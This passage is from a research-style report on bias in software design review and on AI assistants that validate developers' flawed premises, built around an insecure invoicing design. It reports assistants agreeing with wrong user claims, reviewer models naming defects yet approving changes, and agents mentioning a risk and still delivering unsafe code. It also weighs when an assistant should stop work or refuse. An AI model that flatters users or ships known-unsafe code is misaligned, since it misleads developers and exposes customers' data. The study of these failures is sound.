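The researchers concluded that practitioners were more biased than students and benefited more from the workshop. They suspect that practitioners become attached to their systems. Students can freely criticise a finished project, but practitioners spend years improving a product they have to sell, and criticism could make them lose customers or their reputation. One practitioner who had attended the workshop refused to consider splitting up a component because "that's what [colleague] and I have defined as the actual system".

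Attachment is plausible, but the evidence that practitioners are more biased is weak, because they also talked more and about half of the arguments in both groups were biased without the workshop. With the workshop, that share fell slightly further among students. One pair accounts for most of the practitioners' improvement. The partner without the workshop showed 50 signs of bias and the partner with it showed 16, a difference of 34 out of a total of 48 for all eight pairs.

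The measure may also overstate the benefit. It counted an unsupported preference as anchoring, and the workshop taught people to mention alternatives, so some participants may have argued more carefully without changing what they would build. The researchers did not assess the quality of the proposed improvements.

A trained reviewer also has to speak up. In the pilot, partners discussed their system together, and one participant who had attended the workshop kept quiet because their superior dominated the conversation. The researchers separated the partners in the main experiment, but reviewers in a real meeting don't have that protection.

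### Designing with an assistant

Zhou and colleagues watched 14 student and professional developers for signs of bias as they worked with AI. The developers worked on their own projects for an hour each, thinking aloud and using whichever assistant they liked. The researchers had worked with a cognitive psychologist to narrow a list of 239 biases to 90 relevant ones and sort these into 15 categories. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing code or writing a prompt, and marked the biases they saw in each.

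| | Actions | Actions with at least one bias |
|---|---|---|
| Involving an assistant | 808 | 456 (56%) |
| Not involving an assistant | 1,205 | 527 (44%) |
| All | 2,013 | 983 (49%) |

The paper's summary gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved an assistant, but 56.4% is the share of assistant-related actions that were biased. According to these counts, 46% of the biased actions involved an assistant.

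The category that includes automation bias covered 102 of the actions with an assistant and affected 10 of the 14 developers. One asked ChatGPT for a complete dashboard and copied the code without reading it. When the code failed, he did the same with another assistant. The category that includes confirmation bias covered 77 actions. One developer accepted ChatGPT's choice of charting library because he already had it in mind. The same bias can also turn people against an assistant. Another developer dismissed a correct answer from ChatGPT after an earlier one had been poor.

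These figures do not establish that assistants cause bias, because the developers chose when to use them and may have used them for different kinds of work. The practical harm is also unclear. Developers later undid or discarded 29.8% of their biased actions with an assistant, compared with 29.5% of all their actions with one. However, a design flaw might not show up within an hour, so this comparison would miss the most serious mistakes.

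Designers can be critical of an assistant's answers and still consider too few options. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 18 pairs of software professionals up to 90 minutes to design a bicycle parking app. Sixteen pairs used an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. Most participants checked its answers carefully, including the novices, and some discovered things they had forgotten. But its first answer often became the starting point, and only three pairs asked for alternatives.

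Some participants said the assistant had made them more confident in their design, and one called it "good as a verification", but Jackson and colleagues did not measure whether the designs were better. Another participant thought his own wrong assumptions or questions would have led ChatGPT astray if he had worked alone, and that his partner's insights had helped. The sessions ended in February 2024 and used a model that is now old, but users can also ask a newer model misleading questions.

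The participants in the conference discussion agreed that humans should make architectural decisions, answer for the results, and write the rules that developers and agents must follow. They would accept a proposal they did not fully understand only if a mistake could do limited damage. They are not a typical sample of architects, since most of the 18 who answered a questionnaire worked in academia and only five rated themselves proficient or expert in architecture.

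Their rule about limited damage could fail for the invoicing flaw. The choice of ID looks like a small detail of one request, and someone has to recognise the flaw to see that every customer's invoices depend on that choice. People responsible for a decision also may not examine it closely. Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval", in which people who receive frequent requests for confirmation from an agent start to agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. Participants also worried that junior developers now ask an AI instead of an experienced colleague. When that happens, the colleague misses a chance to criticise the plan before the formal review.

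### What reviewers do with an AI's findings

No controlled experiment appears to have measured what code or design reviewers miss after an AI tells them a flawed change is fine. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still listed automation bias among reviewers of AI-written code as a subject for future experiments. The best evidence on the effect of wrong verdicts is the experiment in which radiologists misread far more mammograms after seeing an incorrect AI rating.

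The closest experiment on code gave reviewers a list of problems instead of a verdict. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, and a third started from a review by GPT-4. The rest started from a review that named every planted problem, and the developers believed an AI had written that review.

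| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review naming every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems already in the supplied review | None | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average but added few of the planted problems it had missed. Their final reviews contained 50% of all the planted problems, about the same share that people found working alone. Combining the findings of people working alone with those of GPT-4, which missed 58% of the problems, would have produced reviews containing about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58) if the two overlapped only by chance. A realistic figure is lower because people and models probably both find the obvious problems.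 Still, the 50% result suggests that developers searched less once they had GPT-4's list.

The issues GPT-4 raised beyond the planted ones were mostly minor. Two developers rated their severity at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. One serious mistake it missed was in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The AI reviews did not save time or make the developers more confident.

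The comparison is imprecise because each condition had only 24 reviews. Judging by the reported figures, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. Newer models would also find more of these problems. But the developers accepted almost everything in the complete review, so a better model may give them even less reason to look for what it missed.

The supplied review also led different reviewers to comment on the same lines more often, although each covered about as many lines as before. A second reviewer is useful partly because they look elsewhere, and this benefit shrinks if everyone starts from the same AI review. In the 2020 experiment, a single comment from a colleague did not narrow people's attention this way. A complete review may narrow it because the job looks finished.

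Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after reviewers have submitted their own. Planning poker, a method for estimating how long work will take, follows the same principle. Team members choose their estimates privately and reveal them together, so nobody anchors on a colleague's number. Developers may not welcome the delay, though. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers in a trial at the company WirelessCar generally preferred to see the AI's review first.

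The only test here that concerned designs was a small pilot in which Mbaka and Tuma asked 41 master's students to judge ten real and ten bogus threats to two systems. Some students had a data flow diagram, some had to consult GPT-3.5, some had both, and some had neither. The last column gives *d′*, a measure of how well people tell real threats from bogus ones, calculated from each group's averages.

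| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Diagram and GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

Students with GPT-3.5 accepted more threats of both kinds. Their average *d′* was about the same as the other students' (0.9), so the model seems to have made them more willing to call a threat real but no better at judging which ones were. All the students with GPT-3.5 took its first advice, and they had less security knowledge than the other students. With about ten people in each group, the differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

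A tendency to agree may explain part of the result, although Mbaka and Tuma suspect that invented facts are the cause. The students gave the model a description of a threat and asked for help judging it, so a model that tends to affirm what it reads would confirm too many threats. The same model might also approve too many designs if their descriptions sounded safe. Mbaka and Tuma planned a larger experiment with practitioners.

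Reviewers may be more careful with code when they know an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, reviewers spent more time on code labelled as AI-generated but did not examine it differently. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that disclosing AI use did not bias reviewers' ratings, but that the author's job title did. Neither experiment tested a label saying an AI had approved the work. If job titles also matter in design review, a principal engineer's flawed plan may get much of its credibility from the engineer's title, whether or not an assistant endorsed it.

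### How one opinion comes to count twice

Suppose the invoicing developer asks, "The front end filters by company, so the server can trust the ID. Is this design efficient?" The assistant says it is. The developer writes in the decision record that an AI assistant reviewed the design and found no problems. The reviewer sees only the answer, so they can't tell that the assistant simply accepted the developer's premise.

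When an assistant has endorsed a design, the reviewer seems to have two opinions in its favour, the developer's and the assistant's. If the assistant only repeated what the developer believed, there is just one. The value of the assistant's approval depends on how much more often it approves sound designs than flawed ones when asked the developer's question. A leading question can bring those two approval rates close together, and a reviewer who treats the assistant as an independent colleague will overestimate the difference between them.

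In a hypothetical example, 30% of designs are flawed to begin with. An independent colleague would approve 90% of sound designs and 40% of flawed ones, so each such approval multiplies the odds that a design is sound by 2.25. The author's judgement is as reliable as the colleague's, but the assistant only repeats the author's judgement.

| Opinions in favour | Chance of a flaw, counting each as independent | Actual chance of a flaw |
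|---|---|---|
| The author's | 16% | 16% |
| The author's and the assistant's | 8% | 16% |
| Both, and a second assistant that received the author's description | 4% | 16% |

Real assistants do more than repeat the author, so the risk would usually lie between the two columns. But asking another assistant adds little if it receives the same description, particularly if that description mentions an earlier approval. Shahriar and colleagues found that models flag fewer vulnerabilities when told that code has passed its security checks.

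In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. They said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes. These are self-reports, and reviewers may behave differently under pressure. In *Towards debiasing code review support* (2025), Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues assume that hurried reviewers try to validate code instead of analysing it. They built prototype tools to counter this, but tested only their usability, with eight people.

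Double-counting is most harmful when the assistant has already reassured the author. The next table shows what happens to 100 hypothetical flawed ideas. Without an assistant, authors drop 40 of them, and reviewers catch 30 of the remaining 60.

| Effect of the assistant's approval | Authors drop | Reach review | Reviewers catch | Team builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Authors doubt themselves less | 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
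| Reviewers catch 40% instead of 50% | 40 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 32 | 48 |

With both effects, the team builds 60% more flawed designs. Warier reviewers could prevent this increase, but they would have to catch 62.5% of the flaws that reach them. The team might not notice that its reviewers need to catch more, because they already catch 32 flaws instead of 30. Anyone who judges the reviews by the number of flaws they find would think they had slightly improved.

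## What assistant behaviour would improve design decisions

An assistant can do the most good before the developer has committed to a design. Suppose the invoicing developer writes that the front end filters by company, so the server can trust the ID, and asks for the code. A validating reply might be:

> That's a good plan. The front end already handles the filtering, so the server can use the ID it receives and skip an extra lookup. Here is the code. You may want to tighten access control later.

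A more useful reply might be:

> I wouldn't do this, because a customer can change the company ID in the request and read another company's invoices. The filter on the page can't stop them. You're right that lookups take time, but the server probably reads the session record on every request anyway, and that record can hold the company. Do any of your customers act for several companies? If so, the page can send an ID and the server can check it against the companies they may see. If not, I'll write the session version, with a test that a user from company A is refused company B's invoices. I can also build your version for a demo with made-up data, but it shouldn't go live without a check on the server.

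| Validating reply | Useful reply | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with praise | Opens with the consequence | The developer learns of the risk before receiving working code |
| Repeats the false premise | Explains why the premise is false | The developer can check the explanation without trusting the assistant |
| Mentions only the gain in speed | Accepts the concern about speed and offers two other designs | The developer doesn't have to give up speed to get safety |
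| Asks nothing | Asks about customers with several companies | The answer determines which design fits |
| Supplies code alone | Adds a test that would expose the flaw | A test result can settle the disagreement |
| Puts off access control | Keeps the unchecked version out of the live service | By "later", other code may depend on the flaw |

### Asking for missing requirements and threats

A question can change the developer's idea before it becomes a firm proposal, which interrupts the first of the four steps to harm. For the invoicing service, the assistant could ask about requirements (who needs to see which invoices) and about threats (what a customer could gain by altering a request). Security reminders and lists of requirements had a similar effect in the experiments described earlier, but somebody had to think of supplying them, whereas an assistant can ask these questions without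 the developer having to remember them.

Good evidence on asking questions comes from research on diagnosing faults. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built an assistant that questions people about a technical problem before diagnosing it. They tested it on 100 solved electrical, hydraulic and mechanical cases from online forums. A language model played the person with the problem, using only the part of the forum thread before the solution. The same model then scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the reported cause.

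| Method | Average number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 67.3 |
| Reason first, but ask nothing | 0 | 67.5 |
| Ask up to five questions | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| Reason and ask as needed | 3.7 | 72.8 |
| Full investigation | 5.2 | 79.2 |

Extra reasoning without questions made almost no difference, presumably because reasoning cannot supply facts missing from the description. The full investigation also led by six to eight points when GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the investigating model. However, the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 72.7 to 83.7 for the full investigation and 66.8 to 79.8 for reasoning and asking as needed.

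Asking questions does not always help. Marozzo and Liò cite a medical study in which simply telling models to ask questions could make their diagnoses worse. Design questions can also be harder to answer than questions about a pump. A pump's owner has probably noticed whether it hums, but the invoicing developer may not know whether any customer is an accountant with several clients. The investigating assistant treats "I don't know" as no evidence either way. A design assistant could do the same by leaving the requirement open and choosing a version that is safe whichever answer is true.

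### Testing the developer's idea before adopting it

An assistant can treat a proposal as a hypothesis and look for evidence against it instead of endorsing it by default. It starts by separating the user's observations from their beliefs. For example, "The pump hums but does not start" is an observation, while "I think the non-return valve is faulty" is a belief. The assistant lists a faulty valve as a possible cause but does not treat the user's belief as evidence for it.

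Two lines of reasoning then run side by side. One interviews the user and forms a diagnosis. The other starts with a list of possible causes based only on the original description, gives each a weight, and asks what observation would count against the leading one. If the pump works normally once it has started, for example, a permanent blockage becomes less likely. After each informative answer, the program updates the weights:

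new weight of a cause = (old weight × φ) / (sum of old weight × φ over all causes)

φ measures how well the answer fits the cause. Marozzo and Liò limit it so that one answer can favour one cause over another by a factor of two at most. Suppose a blockage has a weight of 0.6 and a worn starting capacitor has 0.4. An answer that favours the capacitor as strongly as the program allows reduces the blockage to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 0.43. A single answer can therefore overturn a narrow lead but not a large one.

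When the two lines of reasoning disagree, the assistant asks a question whose answer would help distinguish between their explanations. When they agree, it looks for a rival explanation it has not yet challenged. At the end, it replaces the interviewer's diagnosis only if a specific statement in the conversation supports the change.

Searching for evidence against the leading explanation raised the average score more than updating the weights did. The score fell from 79.2 to 74.0 without the search and to 78.5 without the weight updates.

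In the test closest to sycophancy, Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong user suggestion to each of ten problems. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the assistant adopted the wrong suggestion in two cases. They did not test the other methods with these suggestions, so it is unclear whether investigating before answering protects against a user's mistake better than answering at once.

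For the invoicing developer, the hypothesis is that the server can trust the ID, and the test is to request company B's invoices as a user from company A. With pumps, the investigating assistant could ask only about things the user might already have noticed, but a coding agent can often run the decisive test itself.

### Stating the strongest objection first

If the assistant objects to the idea at the second step instead of endorsing it, the developer has a reason to drop it at the third. The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues supports this, and the FPBench results suggest that a simple instruction can make assistants object more often.

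Neither study compared raising an objection before giving the code with raising the same objection after it. The order probably matters, because a developer who already has a working page has less reason to keep reading.

The choice of objection matters too. An assistant could correctly tell the invoicing developer that the code lacks logging, a variable has a confusing name and the page loads slowly. If the problem with the company ID comes seventh on the list, the developer may never get to it. The strongest objection is the one most likely to change the decision, given how probable the problem is and how much damage it could do.

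An objection can also be too narrow, which may be why contradicting examples helped less than random ones in the number puzzle. If the assistant says only that company IDs are easy to guess, the developer may switch to long random IDs and still let the server trust whatever ID it receives. The useful reply names the underlying mistake, which is trusting a request that the customer controls.

### Comparing alternatives

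A developer who sees only one design can accept it or start again, and starting again is unattractive. Seeing alternatives makes it easier to drop the idea at the third step. The debiasing workshop taught architects to list several solutions, and an assistant could list them without being asked.

A comparison helps only if it includes the right criteria. The invoicing service has at least three options.

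| How the server chooses the invoices | Protects other companies' invoices | Works for an accountant with several clients | Extra work for the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the browser's ID | No | Yes | None |
| Uses the company in the session record | Yes | Only with a way to switch companies | Little, if it reads the record anyway |
| Accepts an ID and checks the user's permission | Yes | Yes | A permission check |

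The flawed design comes out ahead in the last two columns. An assistant that compared the options only on flexibility and speed, as the developer might ask it to, would recommend that design for reasons that seem good.

More options don't always lead to a better choice either. Marozzo and Liò also tested Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores many lines of reasoning and discards the weaker ones. It listed an average of 21 possible causes per case, compared with nine for the full investigation, but scored 61.5, below the method that answered at once. The right cause was often on its list, but it chose another one.

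Anthropic apparently asks Claude Code, its coding agent, to compare options when a user asks an open-ended question. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list of instructions that a software company extracted from the product in June 2026, includes one to answer such questions with analysis, options and trade-offs, and to wait for the user's agreement before writing code. A developer who announces a plan has not asked an open-ended question, so the instruction might not apply to the invoicing proposal.

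### Turning a claim into a neutral question

Developers can reduce the pressure on an assistant to agree by leaving their opinion out of their request. The assistant could do the same by restating the request to itself as an open question before answering. For example, it could restate "The server can trust the ID, right?" as "How should the server decide which company's invoices to return?"

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) measured how much a user's stated opinion changes a model's answer. They gave 14 openly available models about 42,000 factual questions, asking each question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. They also varied how the user expressed the opinion. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was wrong.

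The most influential wording presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. The next most harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Opinions the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. Claims of expertise or authority made little difference. Software teams habitually write "we" when they discuss a design, so this result may matter more to them than to most users.

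A neutral question prevents the damage from wrong opinions but also gives up the benefit of right ones. It produces more correct answers overall when

share of opinions that are wrong × accuracy lost to them > share that are right × accuracy gained from them

If neutral questions raised accuracy when people were wrong by as much as they lowered it when people were right, they would raise overall accuracy only for people who are wrong more than half the time. But accuracy is a poor measure of a second opinion, because a developer who is right gains nothing when the assistant repeats their answer. When the question is neutral, the assistant's agreement is at least some evidence that the developer was right.

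Seo and colleagues compared ways of stating an opinion but did not test rewriting questions as a remedy. Their questions needed no context and could be answered in a word or a short phrase. Design questions need a lot of context, and careless rewriting could remove facts along with opinions. For example, a rewrite should keep the fact that "some customers act for several companies" but remove the opinion "so the server can trust the ID".

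### A second model or more effort from the first

A separate reviewer can catch a flaw at the fourth step, after the developer and the first assistant have both accepted it. Teams can pay for a second model or run the same model at higher effort. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides figures for both. Shen and Zhang work at Trust My Bot, whose coding tool uses this type of review.

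The researchers had three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a popular framework for building websites. All the changes passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could run code but did not see the messages from the agents that had written the code. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

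Opus stopped 18 of the 55 wrong changes at low effort and 29 at medium, but only 30 at high. When the researchers repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, none of the verdicts changed. The table's results for pairs of reviewers are calculated from the overlaps the researchers report, assuming that either reviewer can block a change.

| Reviewers | Wrong changes stopped (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Cost per change |
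|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, medium effort | 29 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high effort | 30 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Opus at medium and at high effort | 31 | 2 | $0.215 |
| Haiku, high effort | 27 | 4 | $0.008 |
| Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort | 34 | 4 to 6 | $0.102 |

The mixed pair would cost slightly less than Opus at high effort and stop four more wrong changes, but it would reject at least twice as many correct ones. Up to two of Haiku's rejections were unusable answers, which the researchers counted as rejections.

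Even the mixed pair missed 21 wrong changes, largely because the two models tended to miss the same ones. If their mistakes had been unrelated, Haiku would have stopped about 13 of the 26 changes that Opus missed at medium effort, but it stopped only five. Both models come from Anthropic and probably share much of their training. A model from another company might share fewer of their mistakes, but Shen and colleagues did not test one.

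The stricter tests may also exaggerate the failures. According to a model's check of the original bug reports, 32 of the 55 wrong changes failed a test for behaviour that the report did not require. The changes were also small repairs with a written description of the problem. A second model reviewing the invoicing design would need the requirements and the plan, preferably without the developer's reasons or the first assistant's approval.

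### Stopping until someone resolves the risk

An assistant that mentions a serious risk and then delivers the unsafe version relies on somebody to read the warning and act on it. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, agents mentioned the risk and still delivered the unsafe version in about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern among reviewers, which accepted wrong changes 290 times across all models and effort levels. In 111 of those reviews, the reviewer named the defect that made the change wrong in its written feedback.

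If every such comment had blocked the change, the reviewers would have stopped 64% of the wrong changes instead of 41%. This rule would probably have blocked more correct changes too, but the researchers did not count similar comments in reviews that accepted correct code. Some of the 111 decisions may have been reasonable, because the reviewer saw the behaviour and judged that the bug report didn't require it.

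Stopping interrupts the third step if it makes the developer reconsider, and the fourth if it keeps an unsafe version from going live. None of the experiments discussed here measured how often it would do either. A stop would probably work best if it applied only to the unsafe part and came with a way to end it. For the invoicing service, the agent could write the page, the layout and the tests, but leave out access to real invoices until the service refuses access in the test with another company's ID. Repeating the request should not be enough to end the stop, although agents in the refactoring experiment by Jiang and colleagues often resumed work after a repeated request.

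It is hard to say when an agent should stop. Under one instruction on Piebald's list, agents that work without supervision should proceed with reversible work and stop before destructive actions or changes of scope. Each request handler that trusts the browser's ID looks reversible when the agent writes it, but after forty of them the team can no longer change the design easily, even though no single step was irreversible. A rule for design flaws would need to cover choices that a lot of later work will depend on, such as where the server gets a customer's identity.

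### What the companies ask of their assistants

In July 2025, a user of Claude Code filed a bug report complaining that it said "You're absolutely right!" about everything. A copy of *Claude Code System Prompt* captured on 9 December 2025 has a section headed "Professional objectivity", in which Anthropic told the agent to put "technical accuracy and truthfulness over validating the user's beliefs", to investigate when uncertain, and to avoid phrases such as "You're absolutely right".

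An agent can easily avoid the phrase and still build the flawed page. Other instructions in the same prompt matter as much for the invoicing flaw. Claude Code was supposed to make only changes that were "directly requested or clearly necessary", and to validate data only at a system's boundaries, such as where user input arrives. The company ID is user input, so under this rule the agent should check it. But an agent that assumes the front end has made the ID safe might treat it as internal data and omit the check as unnecessary.

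It is hard to tell whether Claude Code still receives the instruction on objectivity. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*), so the public record depends on outsiders. The reference page *Claude Code* shows that the section on objectivity was still in version 2.1.50, from 20 February 2026. Piebald's list from June has no item with that title, though Anthropic may have moved or reworded the text.

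A month later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with "no measurable loss" on coding evaluations. Coding evaluations might not detect a change in how often the agent accepts a bad design.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and should not offer "empty validation". They say that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. They also compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect other people.

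Each rule partly fits the invoicing proposal, because the design is the developer's but the customers whose invoices could leak have no say in it. The first rule suggests that Claude should object and then build what the developer wants, while the second suggests refusing to build the unsafe part. The useful reply partly satisfies both by offering to build the developer's version for a demo but not for the live service.

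Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, the assistant should not say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes the spec as comparing the ideal assistant to a "firm sounding board". OpenAI noted in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not announce every later update in a blog post, so the wording may have changed since.

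These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave, which is weaker evidence than tests of how the assistants actually behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as partly a target. OpenAI has also published tests of how well its models follow the spec, but they cover only text conversations. The company measures behaviour in agentic settings internally, so the published results do not show how its coding agent responds to a flawed instruction.

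### The costs of more pushback

An assistant that objects more often will catch more flaws but also question more good ideas. In the hypothetical example below, 100 of a team's 1,000 proposals contain a serious flaw. The assistant can tell flawed proposals from sound ones about equally well in both columns, but it objects more readily in one than in the other.

| | Objects sparingly | Objects readily |
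|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals it objects to (of 100) | 60 | 80 |
| Sound proposals it objects to (of 900) | 72 | 180 |
| Share of its objections that are correct | 45% | 31% |
| Time lost to false alarms, at 30 minutes each | 36 hours | 90 hours |

The readier assistant catches 20 more flaws but takes 54 more hours, or 2.7 hours per additional flaw. That time is well spent if a flaw would take weeks to repair, provided developers keep paying attention. Suppose they act on 90% of the correct objections from the sparing assistant but only 60% of those from the readier one, because most of its objections waste their time. They would fix 54 flaws with the sparing assistant and 48 with the readier one. The readier assistant leads to more fixes only if developers act on more than 67.5% of its correct objections.

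One rate of objection need not apply to every decision. If a false alarm costs *F* and an undetected flaw costs *L*, an objection is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *L*)

If a false alarm wastes half an hour and a flaw in access control takes 80 hours to repair, an assistant should object when the chance of a flaw is above 0.6%. For a badly chosen name that takes an hour to change, the threshold is 33%. The formula leaves out the attention that developers lose with each false alarm, so the best thresholds are somewhat higher. Claude Code already offers a similar choice for code review. According to Piebald, its medium setting is meant to produce fewer false alarms, while its high setting is meant to miss fewer problems and keeps uncertain findings unless the code disproves them.

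When a reviewer rejects a correct change, the defect it describes is often real but doesn't matter for the task. Shen and colleagues examined the 27 rejections of correct changes in their experiment. In 18, the reviewer described a real defect that the official repair also had, and in five it described a real defect unrelated to the reported bug. Only one described a defect that did not exist. A developer who receives an objection about a real defect has to decide whether it is worth acting on.

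Requiring an assistant to always state a strong objection would be worse, because it would find one even to a good plan, and its objections would become as uninformative as constant praise. The assistant should be allowed to say that it found no serious problem, ideally with a list of what it checked. For the session-based design, it could report that it tried requests with another company's ID, an expired session and no session, and that the server refused each one. The developer could then see what the approval is based on.

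Developers in several of the experiments ignored good advice about hashing passwords, storing credentials and overfitting, so even a correct warning can fail to change a decision. People may also resent an assistant for objecting, as the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's "objective" chatbot suggest.

Questions also take time. Marozzo and Liò asked ten technically trained people to try their investigating assistant on problems of their own. On a five-point scale, the participants rated its time efficiency at 3.0 and that of an assistant that answered at once at 4.8. They still preferred the investigating assistant overall, by 4.5 to 3.0, perhaps because they wanted to solve real problems. Someone who wants a quick change to a web page may be less patient, and Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary clarifying questions on simple tasks among the habits Claude should avoid.

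Developers also have a right to decide, and often know things that the assistant does not. A team may accept slower code because it is easier to read, or choose an unfashionable database because everyone there understands it. The assistant can state its concern once and then help. It has the strongest reason to keep objecting when the harm would fall on people outside the conversation, such as the invoicing service's customers.

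The assistant could still be wrong. Another part of the invoicing system might already replace the browser's company ID with a verified one before the request reaches the server. In that case, a user from company A who requested company B's invoices would never receive them. The developer could run the test, show the assistant the result and get the code.
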